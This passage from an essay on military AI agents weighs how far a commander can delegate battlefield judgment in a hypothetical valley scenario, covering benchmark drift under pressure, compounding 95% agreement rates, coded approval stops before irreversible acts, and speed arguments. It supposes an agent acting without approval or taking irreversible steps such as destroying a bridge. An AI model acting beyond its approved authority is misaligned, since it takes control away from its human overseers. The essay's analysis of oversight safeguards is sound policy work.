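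That record would be harder to rely on than a lieutenant's. A software update can change an agent overnight, and in the benchmark, adding a few sentences changed some models' answers. The agent may also be working in 50 valleys at once, so a mistake that one lieutenant would make in one place could happen in all of them.

### People who judge badly under stress

Heller (2023), much like Scharre and Horowitz, objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human. The Vincennes shootdown supports this objection. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) warns that leaders can avoid responsibility both by handing lethal decisions to machines and by refusing to use AI that could reasonably be expected to spare civilians.

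Both points are good reasons to decide in peacetime how a ship will defend itself. They apply less to the valley, because months of calm preparation do not help with a situation that nobody foresaw. Someone or something has to judge it when it arises. An agent has the advantage of not being tired or afraid, but Payne's results with deadlines suggest that software can also choose differently under pressure. Finding out whether it would still do better than an exhausted officer would take an experiment that gives both the same two weeks, reports and surprises.

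Until someone runs it, AI can help a stressed officer without replacing them. For example, it could point out that the trucks on the road match yesterday's evacuation notice.

### Software that learns a commander's judgment

Language models can already apply a plainly worded instruction to a case its author never listed. This weakens the older view that machines can only predict and people have to supply all the judgment. A model that has learned from a few thousand of a commander's past rulings might predict the next one very well.

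For minor choices, an accurate prediction of what the commander would say may be good enough, but errors accumulate over a long task. If an agent matches the commander's view 95% of the time and the task in the valley requires 40 decisions, the chance that all 40 match is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Some of the mismatches will be harmless, and a lieutenant would make some too, but others, such as destroying the bridge, cannot be undone.

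Sometimes the commander has not yet formed a view that the software could learn. A commander asked what to do about the dam, or about an enemy column that might be retreating, may need a day to think or may have to ask the government. A capable model can answer immediately, and its answer may be better than the commander's would have been, but signing the original order does not mean the commander made that decision.

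The agent could stop and ask in such cases, but Davidovic points out that recognising them also requires interpretation. The officer can reduce this problem by setting some stopping points in ordinary code. The agent might have to ask before it does anything irreversible, acts outside the valley or attacks a type of target for the first time.

### An enemy who does not wait

CSIS argues that human operators will not be able to keep up with the amount of data and the pace of decisions in future wars. In the valley, most of the fast decisions are narrow, such as whether to shoot down a drone diving at a convoy, while the decision whether to destroy the bridge can usually wait an hour.

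The hard case is an enemy whose own AI agents plan a new attack every minute, each exploiting the response to the last. A force that stops for approval every time may lose the ground it is defending. A commander might then reasonably let an agent respond without approval, just as a commander with no experienced officers left might send an untested one. The commander would be gambling on how the agent behaves, but could limit the possible harm by letting it jam signals and block roads freely while restricting lethal attacks to targets that people have already approved.

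Speed is a weaker argument for letting a machine start a war. As with nuclear retaliation, leaders do not have to act immediately if they know some of their forces will survive a first strike. Governments can make survival more likely by dispersing aircraft and protecting communications before a crisis.
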